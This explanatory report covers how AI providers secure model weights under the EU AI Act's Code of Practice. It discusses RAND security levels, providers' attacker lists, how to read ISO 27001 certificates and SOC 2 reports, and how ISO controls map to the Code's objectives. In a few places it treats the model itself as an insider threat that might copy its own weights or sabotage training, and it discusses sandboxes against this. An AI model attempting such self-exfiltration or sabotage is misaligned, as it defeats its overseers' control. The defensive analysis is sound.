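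METR's example framework, written for developers to adapt, bases the required security level on what a model can do. One of its risk tiers covers models that succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer must reach SL3 before developing such a model. METR warns that the measures it suggests for each tier may not be sufficient, so a provider that copied the SL3 requirement would still have to justify it.

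RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to the methods behind them. It defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) and renames the original ones weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5). It counts 44 attack vectors, and the study's participants rated attacks through people as highly feasible for attackers of every category. An engineer can memorize a training technique, which is not possible with a terabyte of weights.

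An organisation may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for example WSL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the methods. A provider should therefore state which assets its level covers, since Recital 115 names algorithms among the assets to secure and a claim to meet "level 3" is now ambiguous.

SL5, the top of the scale, may also have become more achievable since the 2024 report, which considered it impossible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models under very strict protection and concludes that operators could build such centres today with proven technology, so a provider can no longer dismiss this kind of protection as purely theoretical. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.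 Those uses are very different from a chat product with millions of users, and the design does not cover training.

### Attackers named in providers' frameworks

Several providers had published their own lists of attackers, or something close to one, by the time the Code took effect.

- **Anthropic** named criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees and state programmes with broad, untargeted methods in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its security standard for the models of that time excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.
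- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended SL2 for models with dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.
- **xAI** aimed in its August 2025 risk management framework to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The phrase leaves out states and doesn't settle whether an employee counts.

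None of the three promised that models with the dangerous abilities they expected first would be protected against a determined state attacker. This is realistic, given how little the experts agreed about how to defend against one. A statement such as "we protect our model weights" on a provider's website therefore probably doesn't cover the most capable attackers.

A signatory could not safely copy any of these lists into its Security Goal. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to cover insiders, which SL2 leaves out, and a goal that excluded every employee with real access to the weights would not meaningfully cover them. The providers wrote these documents for their own purposes, and a signatory may set a stricter goal in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared published documents from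 over a dozen companies with the Code's third draft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures, but did not treat these as a sign of legal compliance.

### Whether the law should fix a minimum level

The Code lets each signatory decide how strong an attacker its model must be protected against. General security frameworks have also moved towards letting organisations define their own requirements. RAND points out that without a common yardstick, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. This is tolerable when a company mainly risks its own money, but when most of the harm would fall on other people, the company has a financial reason to choose attackers it can already stop.

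A self-chosen goal is also harder to enforce. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identified security requirements, verification and enforcement among the foundations of a working compliance regime. An inspector who checks a provider against its own modest goal may find that the provider meets it, but learn little about whether the protection is adequate.

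The main argument against a minimum is that it would be wrong for many models. SL3 could be excessive for a model barely more capable than those anyone can download, and too low for one that can attack power grids by itself. RAND expects its benchmarks to need corrections, and warns that a prescriptive framework can shift a security team's attention from actual weaknesses to a checklist. Providers able to do better may also stop once they meet a legal minimum.

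These objections are stronger against a fixed list of measures than against a fixed attacker. The law could require every non-exempt model to withstand an OC3 operation and leave the means to the provider, which would keep most of the flexibility. It would also remove the ambiguity in Measure 6.1, where "non-state external threats" can mean a gang or a hobbyist. This minimum would be too low for some models, but the provider would still have to consider its own model's capabilities. On balance, a minimum attacker seems better than none, though the disagreement among RAND's experts suggests it should not be set above OC3 for now.

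The AI Office has no such minimum to apply, but it can still compare signatories' goals and conclude that a goal was too low for the model.

### Writing the invented provider's goal

A hurried security team might write this:

> We protect our models against malicious internal and external actors through industry-leading security and an ISO 27001-certified ISMS.

This goal is useless because it is impossible to fail. It mentions insiders and outsiders but doesn't specify how capable they are or whether they include states. The certificate doesn't belong in the goal, which should describe only attackers.

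A usable version takes longer to write:

> Our security measures are intended to prevent the theft, unauthorised release or alteration of Model A, including unreleased versions, wherever we hold a copy: the leased cluster, backups, research storage and the servers behind our API and chat product. They are intended to stop (1) outside groups of up to about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to $1 million; (2) any single employee or contractor of ours or of the cluster's owner, including people with authorised access to the weights and anyone whom a criminal group has bribed or threatened; (3) state-backed groups that use known methods against many targets at once; and (4) the model itself, if it tries to copy its weights or interfere with training. They are not intended to stop an intelligence service that targets us specifically. We do not currently expect to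 be targeted in this way, because several competitors have more capable models and our tests found no ability in Model A that a state would lack. We will review this judgement every six months, and before we train any model that we expect to reach our next risk tier. We forecast such a model for late 2027 and will begin preparing the cluster for OC4 attackers in 2026.

The AI Office can disagree with this goal because some of its claims could be wrong. The exclusion of intelligence services is the easiest to challenge. A state might steal from several companies at once, or choose this provider because its competitors are better defended. If the provider has seen signs of such interest, it must include that state among the attackers it protects against. The line between (2) and the exclusion is also hard to draw, since an intelligence service may work through an employee. The measures against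 a bribed engineer will help in that case, but the provider has not promised that they will be enough.

The provider can also name these attackers in its ISO 27001 risk assessment, instead of using a general entry such as "hackers". An auditor will then check whether the provider has assessed and treated its risks on that basis, but only within the scope of the certificate.

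## Reading an ISO 27001 certificate

An ISO 27001 certificate is usually a few pages long, mostly lists of sites and services. It does not describe safeguards or report test results. To judge how strong it is as evidence, a reader has to know what the auditors do before a company gets one, and work out from the certificate's details which parts of the company they could have examined.

### How the audit works

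Certification starts with an audit in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the ISMS documents, including the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, inspect records and watch people work to find out whether the organisation does what its documents describe. If a policy requires managers to review access rights every quarter, an auditor might ask for the last four reviews of one system and check that the accounts marked for removal are gone.

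Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the ISMS can achieve its intended results, for example if the company has never carried out an internal audit, and minor if it is an isolated lapse, such as one missed review. The company must correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction, before the certificate can be issued. For a minor one, the company only needs a plan to correct it that the certification body accepts. A company can therefore receive a certificate while it still has known weaknesses, and the certificate does not list them.

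Certificates run for three years, with surveillance audits every year, as Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026) explains. A surveillance audit covers only part of the ISMS, but the certification body carries out a fuller recertification audit before the three years are up. Amazon Web Services announced in *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available* that its audit had ended "with no findings". This is a good result, but it means only that the auditors found no failure to meet the standards in what they examined. Unlike penetration testers, auditors do not try to break into systems.

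Certification audits are quite short. ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for bodies that certify an ISMS, has a table of audit times by headcount. For 876 to 1,175 people, a range that includes the invented provider's 1,000 staff, the first audit starts at 18.5 auditor days (two auditors working for one day count as two). The certification body can raise this figure for a complex organisation or lower it by up to 30%, to about 13 days. Each of the two surveillance audits takes roughly a third as long as the first audit, or about six days, so the provider would get around 31 auditor days in a three-year cycle.

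Only people who work within the scope count towards the length of the audit. If 400 of the 1,000 staff do, the starting figure is 15 days, so leaving out 60% of them shortens the first audit by only 19%. Saving on audit fees is therefore a poor reason to leave a training cluster out of the scope.

In this time auditors can only take samples. If a company has many similar sites, they may visit only some of them. A common rule for the first audit is to visit the square root of the total number of sites, so 10 out of 100. The Google certificate issued by EY CertifyPoint (2024), the certification arm of the accounting firm EY, lists more than 100 data centres. Its small print refers to the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and adds that the certificate doesn't express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. EY CertifyPoint (2026) used this wording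 on a later certificate for Google's quality management. Certification bodies have an interest in limiting their liability, but the disclaimer also fairly describes what such an audit can establish.

### Why two certified companies can differ so much

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO 27001 requires an organisation to set its own criteria for which risks it will accept. Suppose two AI companies score risks by multiplying likelihood (1 to 5) by impact (1 to 5). Both rate theft of their model weights by a criminal group as unlikely (2) but very damaging (5), which gives a score of 10.

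The first company accepts every risk up to 12, so it keeps its existing protection. The second accepts nothing above 6, so it moves the weights to isolated servers and requires two people to approve each copy. This lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5. The auditors check that each company applied its criteria consistently and that the people responsible for the risk approved the remaining risk. Both companies pass and receive certificates that look the same.

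An auditor may well question risk acceptance criteria that seem absurd, but ISO 27001 sets no maximum risk score that a company may accept. The certificate includes neither the criteria nor the risk assessment's entry on weight theft, so anyone who wants to know how well the model weights are protected should ask for both.

### Seven checks, in order

A reader can make most of these checks in a few minutes. The early ones show whether the certificate is genuine and current. If it isn't, there is little point in studying its scope.

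The reader should first check whether the body that issued the certificate is accredited. According to Google's *ISO 27001 Certification*, the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited EY CertifyPoint, and the council belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose member countries recognise these certificates. When Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, it named both the issuer, Schellman Compliance, and the body that had accredited Schellman, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A certificate fails this check if it has no accreditation mark, if the mark comes from a body outside the IAF's network, or if the certifier is accredited for another standard, such as quality management, but not for ISO 27001. Since anyone can alter a PDF, the reader should also look up the certificate number in the certifier's own directory or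 the IAF's public database.

The certificate should also name the 2022 edition, ISO/IEC 27001:2022. Certificates for the 2013 edition ceased to be valid at the end of October 2025, so a provider that still presents one has missed the transition or sent an old file. Companies often also list related standards, such as ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018 for cloud services and 27701 for privacy. These don't replace ISO 27001, and neither does ISO/IEC 42001.

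A certificate can carry several dates, so its validity is easy to misread. EY CertifyPoint first issued the Google certificate in May 2021 and re-issued it in January 2024, but it expired in May 2024. A reader who counted three years from the re-issue would have thought it valid until 2027. An expired copy on a website doesn't mean the company has lost its certification, since newer versions often exist, but a provider that submits evidence to a regulator should send the current one. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires, and only the certifier's records will show this.

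The reader should then compare the legal entity on the certificate with the company that has the duty under Article 55. The AWS certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2023) names Amazon Web Services, Inc. and extends to affiliates that provide or contribute to the listed services, so an affiliate that only trains models might not be covered. Similar company names can also cause confusion. A search for "Mistral" in the directory of the certifier BSI can lead to BSI's *Mistral Data Limited*, which shows a valid ISO 27001 certificate for a London company that builds data software, not for the French AI developer Mistral AI.

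The next item to check is the list of sites, which should include every place where the company keeps or handles the assets in question. The Google certificate lists data centres and dozens of offices, from Accra to Zurich. If a certificate gives only a headquarters address, the auditors may never have visited the building with the servers. This can be legitimate, because a company that rents all its computing has no data centre of its own to list, but evidence about the building must then come from the computing provider.

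The scope statement matters most and needs to be read word by word. The scope of the Google certificate is "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure". Production infrastructure runs live services, so the second phrase suggests, but does not establish, that research systems are excluded. The AWS scope is "bounded by specified services", which AWS lists on a web page. One company can also hold several certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued Google a separate one for its advertising products, so the claim "Google is ISO 27001 certified" is too imprecise to check.

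A certificate whose scope names only customer products is poor evidence for Article 55. A very broad scope, such as "the provision of AI services", is little better, because readers can't tell what it leaves out. ISO 27001 requires the organisation to document its scope in full, and the Google certificate refers to an internal manual for the exact limits. A reader with enough authority should ask for the full scope document.

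The last thing to check is the Statement of Applicability. The certificate should give its version or date, and the provider should be able to produce the same version. The statement records which controls the company chose, why, and whether it has implemented each one. Google's statement of August 2023 included all 93 controls in Annex A, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* includes a Statement of Applicability. It is a bad sign if the company has excluded a control for reasons that don't fit its business, or marked one as necessary but "planned". Including every control doesn't show that protection is strong, because the statement shows that a control exists but not how strict it is.

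### SOC 2 reports

Many AI companies offer a SOC 2 report alongside or instead of an ISO 27001 certificate. An accounting firm issues the report under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, after assessing the company's controls against the institute's criteria. Every SOC 2 report must cover security, and it may also cover any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

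A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually between three and twelve months. If managers are supposed to approve every new account, the accountants might check 25 of the 300 accounts created that year for approval. They record the test and its result, including any account without an approval.

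The reader of a SOC 2 Type II report learns much more than the reader of a certificate, because the report describes the system, lists the controls and gives the exceptions that the accountants found. However, the report isn't public. According to xAI's *Security*, customers can see details after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI shows its report to users with an account on its portal. OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and every SOC 2 subject except processing integrity.

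| | ISO 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type II report |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Accredited certification body | Accounting firm |
| Subject | Whether the ISMS meets the standard | Whether stated controls worked during a period |
| Who chooses the controls | The company, with Annex A as a check | The company, to meet the criteria |
| What a customer can usually read | Certificate, sometimes the Statement of Applicability | Description, controls, tests and exceptions, under confidentiality |
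| Result | Certificate valid for three years | Opinion on a past period |

SOC 2 has some of the same weaknesses. The company decides which system the report covers and writes its own controls, so the accountants may only be confirming that an undemanding control worked as intended. The report may also leave out suppliers' controls, which is called the carve-out method. A provider that leases its training cluster could therefore have a report with no exceptions even though the accountants never tested the controls at the building where the weights are stored. Still, if a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate both cover the cluster, the report is probably better evidence, because an official can see what the accountants tested.

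### What seven providers publish

The large model developers describe their certificates mainly for business customers, who want to know whether their data is safe. The passages on certification in the pages below do not mention Article 55 or describe the certificate as proof of compliance with it.

OpenAI is relatively specific about scope. Its portal lists three services covered by its certificate, and a newer table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that six of its eight enterprise products, including the API and the programming assistant Codex, are in scope for ISO 27001, ISO 27701 and SOC 2. Anthropic lists an ISO 27001:2022 certificate in a help article on its commercial products and provides copies on request. Mistral tells customers that it "complies with" the standard, which is a weaker claim than holding a certificate, though its reports are also available on request.

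The cloud companies' wording is on their certificates and on long lists of services. Google Cloud (2026) includes the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI, Google's service for building on models. AWS (2026) includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to models, and SageMaker AI, which lets them train their own. Microsoft's wording comes from a Schellman certificate that expired in June 2026.

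| Company | Published wording on ISO 27001 | Research systems, training clusters and stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services"; more products in the 2026 table | Not stated; the table lists only products |
| Anthropic | ISO 27001:2022 for commercial products, without scope wording | Not stated |
| Google | "selected production infrastructure", plus a list of services | Not stated; "production" suggests that research systems are outside |
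| Microsoft | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure" | Not stated; "development" refers to the services |
| Amazon | "bounded by specified services" of AWS, plus a list | Not stated for Amazon's own models |
| Mistral | "complies with" ISO 27001/27701, without scope wording | Not stated |
| xAI | None in its FAQ answer on compliance, which claims SOC 2 Type 2 | Not stated |

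A certificate's scope may include model weights even if the certificate doesn't mention them. When a model answers requests through a certified API, a copy of its weights is on the servers behind that API, and those servers are probably within the scope. OpenAI tells customers that an outside auditor has evaluated "the infrastructure supporting" its API and business products. It is less clear whether the scope includes the original weights on a training cluster, earlier versions or unreleased models.

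A few details suggest that the companies limit certification to their live services. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a document on a Texas certification, places Anthropic's API in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". SOC 2 is a separate audit from ISO 27001, but a company would have good reason to use the same boundary for both. Any of the seven may still have included its research systems in a scope document that only customers or auditors can see. An official at the AI Office should ask each company whether it has done so, rather than assume an answer either way.

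The cloud companies' certificates also matter to providers that rent computing from them. If a provider trains its model on AWS, Amazon's certificate is evidence about Amazon's buildings, hardware and staff, but not about the passwords and settings that the provider controls.

### Whether certification reduces breaches

A certificate would be stronger evidence of security if certified companies suffered fewer breaches than similar uncertified companies. There is little research on this for ISO 27001. Most quantitative studies measure financial results, which researchers can look up for any listed company, while many breaches never become public.

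*Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca, Culot et al., 2022) compared US-listed companies that had gained the certificate with similar companies that had not, and found higher profitability, sales and labour productivity among the certified ones. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no clear financial benefit. Even if the more favourable result is right, it may have nothing to do with breaches, because many business customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can raise sales without improving security.

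The best-known figure on outcomes is for a different scheme, Cyber Essentials. The UK government reports that organisations with this certificate make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than organisations without it. The government-backed certificate covers five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. For the basic version, a company fills in a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

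As the government quotes it, this figure compares two groups and does not come from an experiment. Companies that apply for Cyber Essentials probably care more about security and might have made fewer claims anyway. The groups may also differ in size and industry. Many small UK companies receive a free insurance policy with their certificate, and some may not think to claim on it, which would lower the certified group's claim rate if the comparison includes those policies. These effects could account for much of the difference, though probably not all of it.

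*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) examined how well the scheme's five safeguards would protect small companies' networks against 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The safeguards would have stopped or weakened nearly all of the attacks, but these attacks used widely available tools. The result doesn't extend to a criminal group that spends months on one target. It is also evidence only for those five safeguards, whereas ISO 27001 lets each company choose its own.

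Selection can also work in the other direction, if less trustworthy organisations are more likely to seek certification. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. An accredited ISO 27001 audit is much harder to pass, so the effect is probably weaker for ISO 27001. A fair comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified companies would also have to account for differences in detection, because a company with good logging discovers breaches that others never notice.

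Certification doesn't rule out a serious breach. In May and June 2023, a hacking group broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce. Microsoft held ISO 27001 certificates for its cloud services at the time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the group to China and called the intrusion preventable.

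The hackers had a signing key from 2016 that let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused an outage, and had no automatic system instead. The key was for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw it also worked for business email. The US State Department noticed the intrusion, and the board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

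One case can't show how often certified companies suffer breaches. This one is relevant to Article 55 because the stolen file, like model weights, was small, very valuable and usable elsewhere by the thief. A weakness in one system also gave access to another, which is a reason to be careful about any certificate that covers a company's products but not the systems connected to them.

### The invented provider's certificate

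The invented provider sends the AI Office a two-page certificate. An official who goes through the seven checks might make these notes:

| Check | What the certificate shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Certifier accredited by a member of the IAF; number matches the certifier's directory | Good |
| Edition | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Good |
| Validity | March 2025 to March 2028 | Good, if the certifier confirms the 2026 surveillance audit |
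| Legal entity | The company that places the model on the EU market | Good |
| Sites | Headquarters and one support office | No data centre and no cluster |
| Scope | "Development, operation and support of the API and chat product" | Training and stored weights not mentioned |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 4; leaves out several physical controls because suppliers run the data centres | Evidence needed from the suppliers |

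The provider might argue that "development" of the chat product includes training the model behind it. The wording allows this reading, so the official asks for the scope document, the inventory of assets and the plan for the last audit. The inventory omits the storage on the leased cluster, and the plan includes no interview with anyone who works there, so "development" evidently meant writing the software around the model.

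The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence of how the provider manages security for the two products, and probably for the copies of the weights that run behind them. If 400 people work within its scope, the first audit took around 15 auditor days, none of them spent on the cluster. The provider can ask the cluster's owner for its certificate and SOC 2 report and check them the same way. Those documents may cover the building and the hardware, but the provider needs separate evidence about its own engineers' access to the cluster.

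The provider could also ask the certifier to extend the scope at the surveillance audit due in early 2027, perhaps to "the training, storage and operation of general-purpose AI models, including their weights, on the leased cluster and the servers behind the API and chat product". It should then send the AI Office the new certificate, its criteria for accepting risk and its assessment of weight theft. If the provider accepts every risk scored 12 or lower and scores weight theft at 10, the AI Office can see that it has decided not to reduce that risk further.

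## Comparing ISO 27001 with the Code's 25 security objectives

If the hypothetical provider extends its certificate to cover the training cluster and the weights, the auditors will look at the right systems, but ISO 27001 still determines what they check there. Appendix 4 of the Code is the obvious list to compare the standard with. Signatories have to work towards its 25 objectives, and a provider that has not signed needs the same comparison for its gap analysis.

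### How to compare the two lists

Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with a measure for reaching it. One objective is to prevent people from copying the weights to devices the company does not manage. The measure is to control access on every device that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

The 25 measures are a minimum, because a signatory must meet its Security Goal with appropriate measures "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "including" as introducing the minimum. Every Security Goal must also cover "non-state external threats". Measure 6.1 does not describe these threats, but the glossary defines them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A goal that covers only hobbyists therefore falls short of the Code, and a signatory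 has to judge the strength of its controls against such a group.

Annex A of ISO 27001 states each control in a sentence or two, as something the organisation "shall" do. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002:2022, adds guidance on the same controls, worded as what an organisation "should" do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) is a national edition with identical text. Auditors certify companies only against ISO 27001, so the guidance is useful for interpreting a control but is not binding.

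The objectives fall into three groups. An objective has no counterpart if no control in Annex A has the same purpose. If a control does, the classification depends on whether a provider could apply it, pass its audit and still not do what the Code's measure describes. Where this is unlikely, ISO 27001 requires the measure in comparable terms. Where it could easily happen, the match is conditional, meaning the provider meets the objective only if it chose a strong enough version of the control and put the weights in scope.

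### General security

The four general objectives are the closest to ordinary corporate security, and three of them have comparable controls in ISO 27001. The Code requires email filtering against phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files), a policy on removable media such as USB sticks, and regular software updates. Annex A's controls on malware, storage media and technical vulnerabilities lead to much the same result. Email is the weakest match because the malware control does not mention phishing, but the ISO guidance recommends scanning attachments, and a certified company without an email filter would be unusual.

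The remaining objective is to keep unauthorised users off the network, and here the Code is more demanding. Its measure includes:

- **multi-factor authentication**, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key
- **802.1X**, a standard under which a device must identify itself before it can join the network
- **zero-trust architecture**, in which systems check every request, even one from inside the company's own network

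Annex A requires "secure authentication" and managed access rights but does not list specific measures. The guidance recommends multi-factor authentication for "critical information systems" and suggests that organisations consider zero trust, but the company decides which systems are critical. A provider that uses multi-factor authentication for its payment system but not its research network could therefore pass the audit, so the match with the Code depends on which systems the provider chooses to protect.

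### Stored and running weights

Six objectives protect "unreleased model parameters", but the Code does not define "unreleased". Its security commitment lasts until the provider publishes or deletes the weights, so the term most likely covers the weights of deployed models as well as those of models still in training.

Five of the six have a conditional match. The Code requires a registry of all devices and locations where the weights are stored, and Annex A requires an inventory of information assets. The Code requires alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, such as a private laptop, and Annex A requires measures against data leakage. A company may have configured its leakage tools to recognise customer records but not weights.

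The Code also requires the provider to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit and to keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that keeps keys separate from the files they unlock. The provider may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so that no readable copy stays on a disk. Annex A requires rules for cryptography and for handling information, and the guidance recommends protecting temporary copies as well as the original. The provider writes these rules, so they might not include the Code's specific requirements.

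For data centres, the Code requires limiting entry to people who need it and regularly inspecting the premises for unauthorised people or devices. Annex A of ISO 27001 requires entry controls and continuous monitoring of the premises. Annex A is arguably stricter about unauthorised people, but it does not mention unauthorised devices.

The sixth objective, protecting the weights while a computer is using them, has no real counterpart in ISO 27001. Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way through a network, but a processor normally needs the unencrypted weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps them in a sealed-off part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator is supposed to be able to read them there. The Code calls for this hardware to be "attested", in a different sense from an auditor's attestation.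 The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, which the provider can check before giving the machine the decryption key.

No control in Annex A requires anything like this. The closest passage is in the guidance on application security. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it lists protection of data "while being processed" among the possible requirements for an application, but doesn't mention hardware. The gap matters most to a provider that leases its cluster, because another company's staff administer the machines. Many providers will also find this measure the hardest to carry out, because older AI chips don't support it. The Code requires it only "as appropriate".

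### Interfaces to the weights

An interface here is any program or command through which people or software access the model weights while the weights are in use. A hardened interface lets its users do their work without giving them the weight files. For example, a researcher might send test questions to a model through an internal tool, while an engineer who maintains the storage can open the files directly. The Code calls the engineer's access "non-hardened" and requires the provider to limit how many people have it.

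Annex A requires companies to restrict "privileged access rights", which has a similar purpose. The guidance describes these as rights to do things that typical users cannot do. If every researcher in a laboratory can open the weights, the company may not regard this access as privileged, in which case the control would not reduce the number of people who have it. The Code also requires explicit authorisation of every person and program with access, and a security review of the software behind each interface. Annex A requires managed access rights and security testing during development, but the company decides how thorough they are, so they match these two measures only if they are thorough enough.

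The last objective in this group is to reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights through an interface. The Code gives the example of output rate limiting, which caps how much data can leave in a given time. A one-terabyte model takes about two hours to pass through an internal interface at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

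The Code calls for hardening the interfaces to model weights and mentions rate limits only as one way to do this. Annex A does not mention rate limits, and the guidance on data leakage lists channels such as email, file transfers and portable storage, but not model output. However, Annex A's leakage control applies to any system that processes sensitive information, so a provider that applied it thoroughly to its model weights would also have to consider the interfaces to them. Annex A therefore matches the Code's measure only if the provider applies the control in this way, and a stricter reader could say that it does not match at all.

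### Insiders, including the model

Besides disgruntled employees and the models themselves, the Code's glossary counts senior managers, infiltrators and accidental leaks as insider threats.

ISO 27001 matches the Code well on personnel security. The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control this access. Annex A requires checks on everyone the company hires, repeated "on an ongoing basis". The Code also requires training on how to recognise and report insider threats. Annex A requires security training in general, and the guidance suggests topics such as passwords and incident reporting, so a company's course may not cover insider threats.

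The other two objectives in this group concern the model itself. The Code requires sandboxes around models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes these sandboxes as isolated testing environments. A model that writes and runs code in a sandbox can reach only the files and connections its task needs.

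Annex A contains some of the same techniques. It requires companies to separate their networks and to keep development, testing and live systems apart. The guidance on malware recommends isolating environments "where catastrophic consequences can occur", and the guidance on identities recommends independent oversight of non-human users' accounts. A certified provider may therefore already have many parts of a good sandbox. But these controls are meant to stop intruders, malicious software and mistakes. If a provider's risk assessment does not list its own model as a possible threat, nothing in Annex A will lead it to sandbox the model. The objective therefore has no counterpart, although this is one of the closer judgements.

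To reduce the risk of sabotage, the Code requires providers to check training data for signs of tampering. Annex A requires control over changes to information systems, and the guidance recommends automated checks for unauthorised changes to important data. These measures help protect data once it is on the provider's own systems. But much training data comes from outside, where the provider cannot restrict who changes it, so the provider must also examine the content, which no Annex A control covers.

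### Assurance

The last seven objectives are about checking whether the other safeguards work. Two of them have comparable controls in Annex A. The Code requires tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual laptops and servers, while an intrusion detection system (IDS) typically monitors network traffic. The Code also requires a security team to deal with the alerts. Annex A requires monitoring of networks, systems and applications for "anomalous behaviour" and has several controls on handling incidents. An auditor might accept monitoring that leaves out some devices, so the match is a little less certain for detection than for response.

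Four more objectives have conditional matches:

- **External security reviews.** The Code requires these regularly if the provider's own expertise is inadequate. Annex A requires independent reviews, but a company's internal auditors can carry them out.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers play the part of attackers and try to get into networks and buildings. The ISO guidance recommends penetration tests or vulnerability assessments, which need not include buildings.
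- **Bug bounties.** The provider pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses in its public services. The guidance says only that organisations should consider this.
- **A reporting channel for outsiders.** Annex A requires a channel for the company's own personnel. The guidance extends it to the public.

The remaining measure is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the Code does not explain. Its stated objective is to validate the safeguards against insiders, which suggests an exercise, such as the security team asking an engineer for access that the rules forbid to see whether the engineer refuses and reports the request. Annex A does not require such exercises. If the measure only means repeated background checks, the ISO control on screening already covers it. Employment law may restrict the exercises in some member states, so a provider should take legal advice first.

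### The mapping and its totals

The table gives the nearest control for every objective. A question mark means a reasonable reader could put the objective in a neighbouring class.

| Appendix 4 | Objective, with the Code's measure | Nearest Annex A control | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) | Prevent unauthorised network access (strong access management) | 5.15 to 5.18, access; 8.5, authentication | Conditional |
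| 4.1(2) | Reduce social engineering (email filtering) | 8.7, malware | Comparable (?) |
| 4.1(3) | Reduce risks from portable devices (media policy) | 7.10, storage media | Comparable |
| 4.1(4) | Reduce exploitation of software flaws (updates) | 8.8, technical vulnerabilities | Comparable |
| 4.2(1) | Account for all copies of the weights (registry) | 5.9, inventory | Conditional |
| 4.2(2) | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices (access management, alerts) | 8.12, data leakage | Conditional |
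| 4.2(3) | Protect weights in storage and transit (256-bit encryption) | 8.24, cryptography | Conditional |
| 4.2(4) | Protect weights in temporary storage (decryption to memory only) | 5.10, handling rules; 8.24, cryptography | Conditional |
| 4.2(5) | Protect weights during use (confidential computing) | 8.26, application security, in guidance only | No counterpart |
| 4.2(6) | Prevent unauthorised physical access (restricted entry, inspections) | 7.2, entry; 7.4, monitoring | Conditional (?) |
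| 4.3(1) | Prevent unnecessary access (authorisation, six-monthly checks) | 5.18, access rights | Conditional |
| 4.3(2) | Reduce flaws in interfaces (security review) | 8.29, security testing | Conditional |
| 4.3(3) | Reduce extraction through interfaces (hardening, such as rate limits) | 8.12, data leakage | Conditional (?) |
| 4.3(4) | Reduce risk from insiders and compromised accounts (few people with direct access) | 8.2, privileged access | Conditional |
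| 4.4(1) | Keep hostile applicants away from the weights | 6.1, screening | Comparable |
| 4.4(2) | Raise awareness of insider threats (training) | 6.3, training | Conditional |
| 4.4(3) | Reduce self-exfiltration (sandboxes) | 8.22 and 8.31, separation | No counterpart (?) |
| 4.4(4) | Reduce sabotage of training and use (data checks) | 8.32, change management | No counterpart (?) |
| 4.5(1) | Validate effectiveness externally (security reviews) | 5.35, independent review | Conditional |
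| 4.5(2) | Validate network and physical access (red-teaming) | 8.8, technical vulnerabilities | Conditional |
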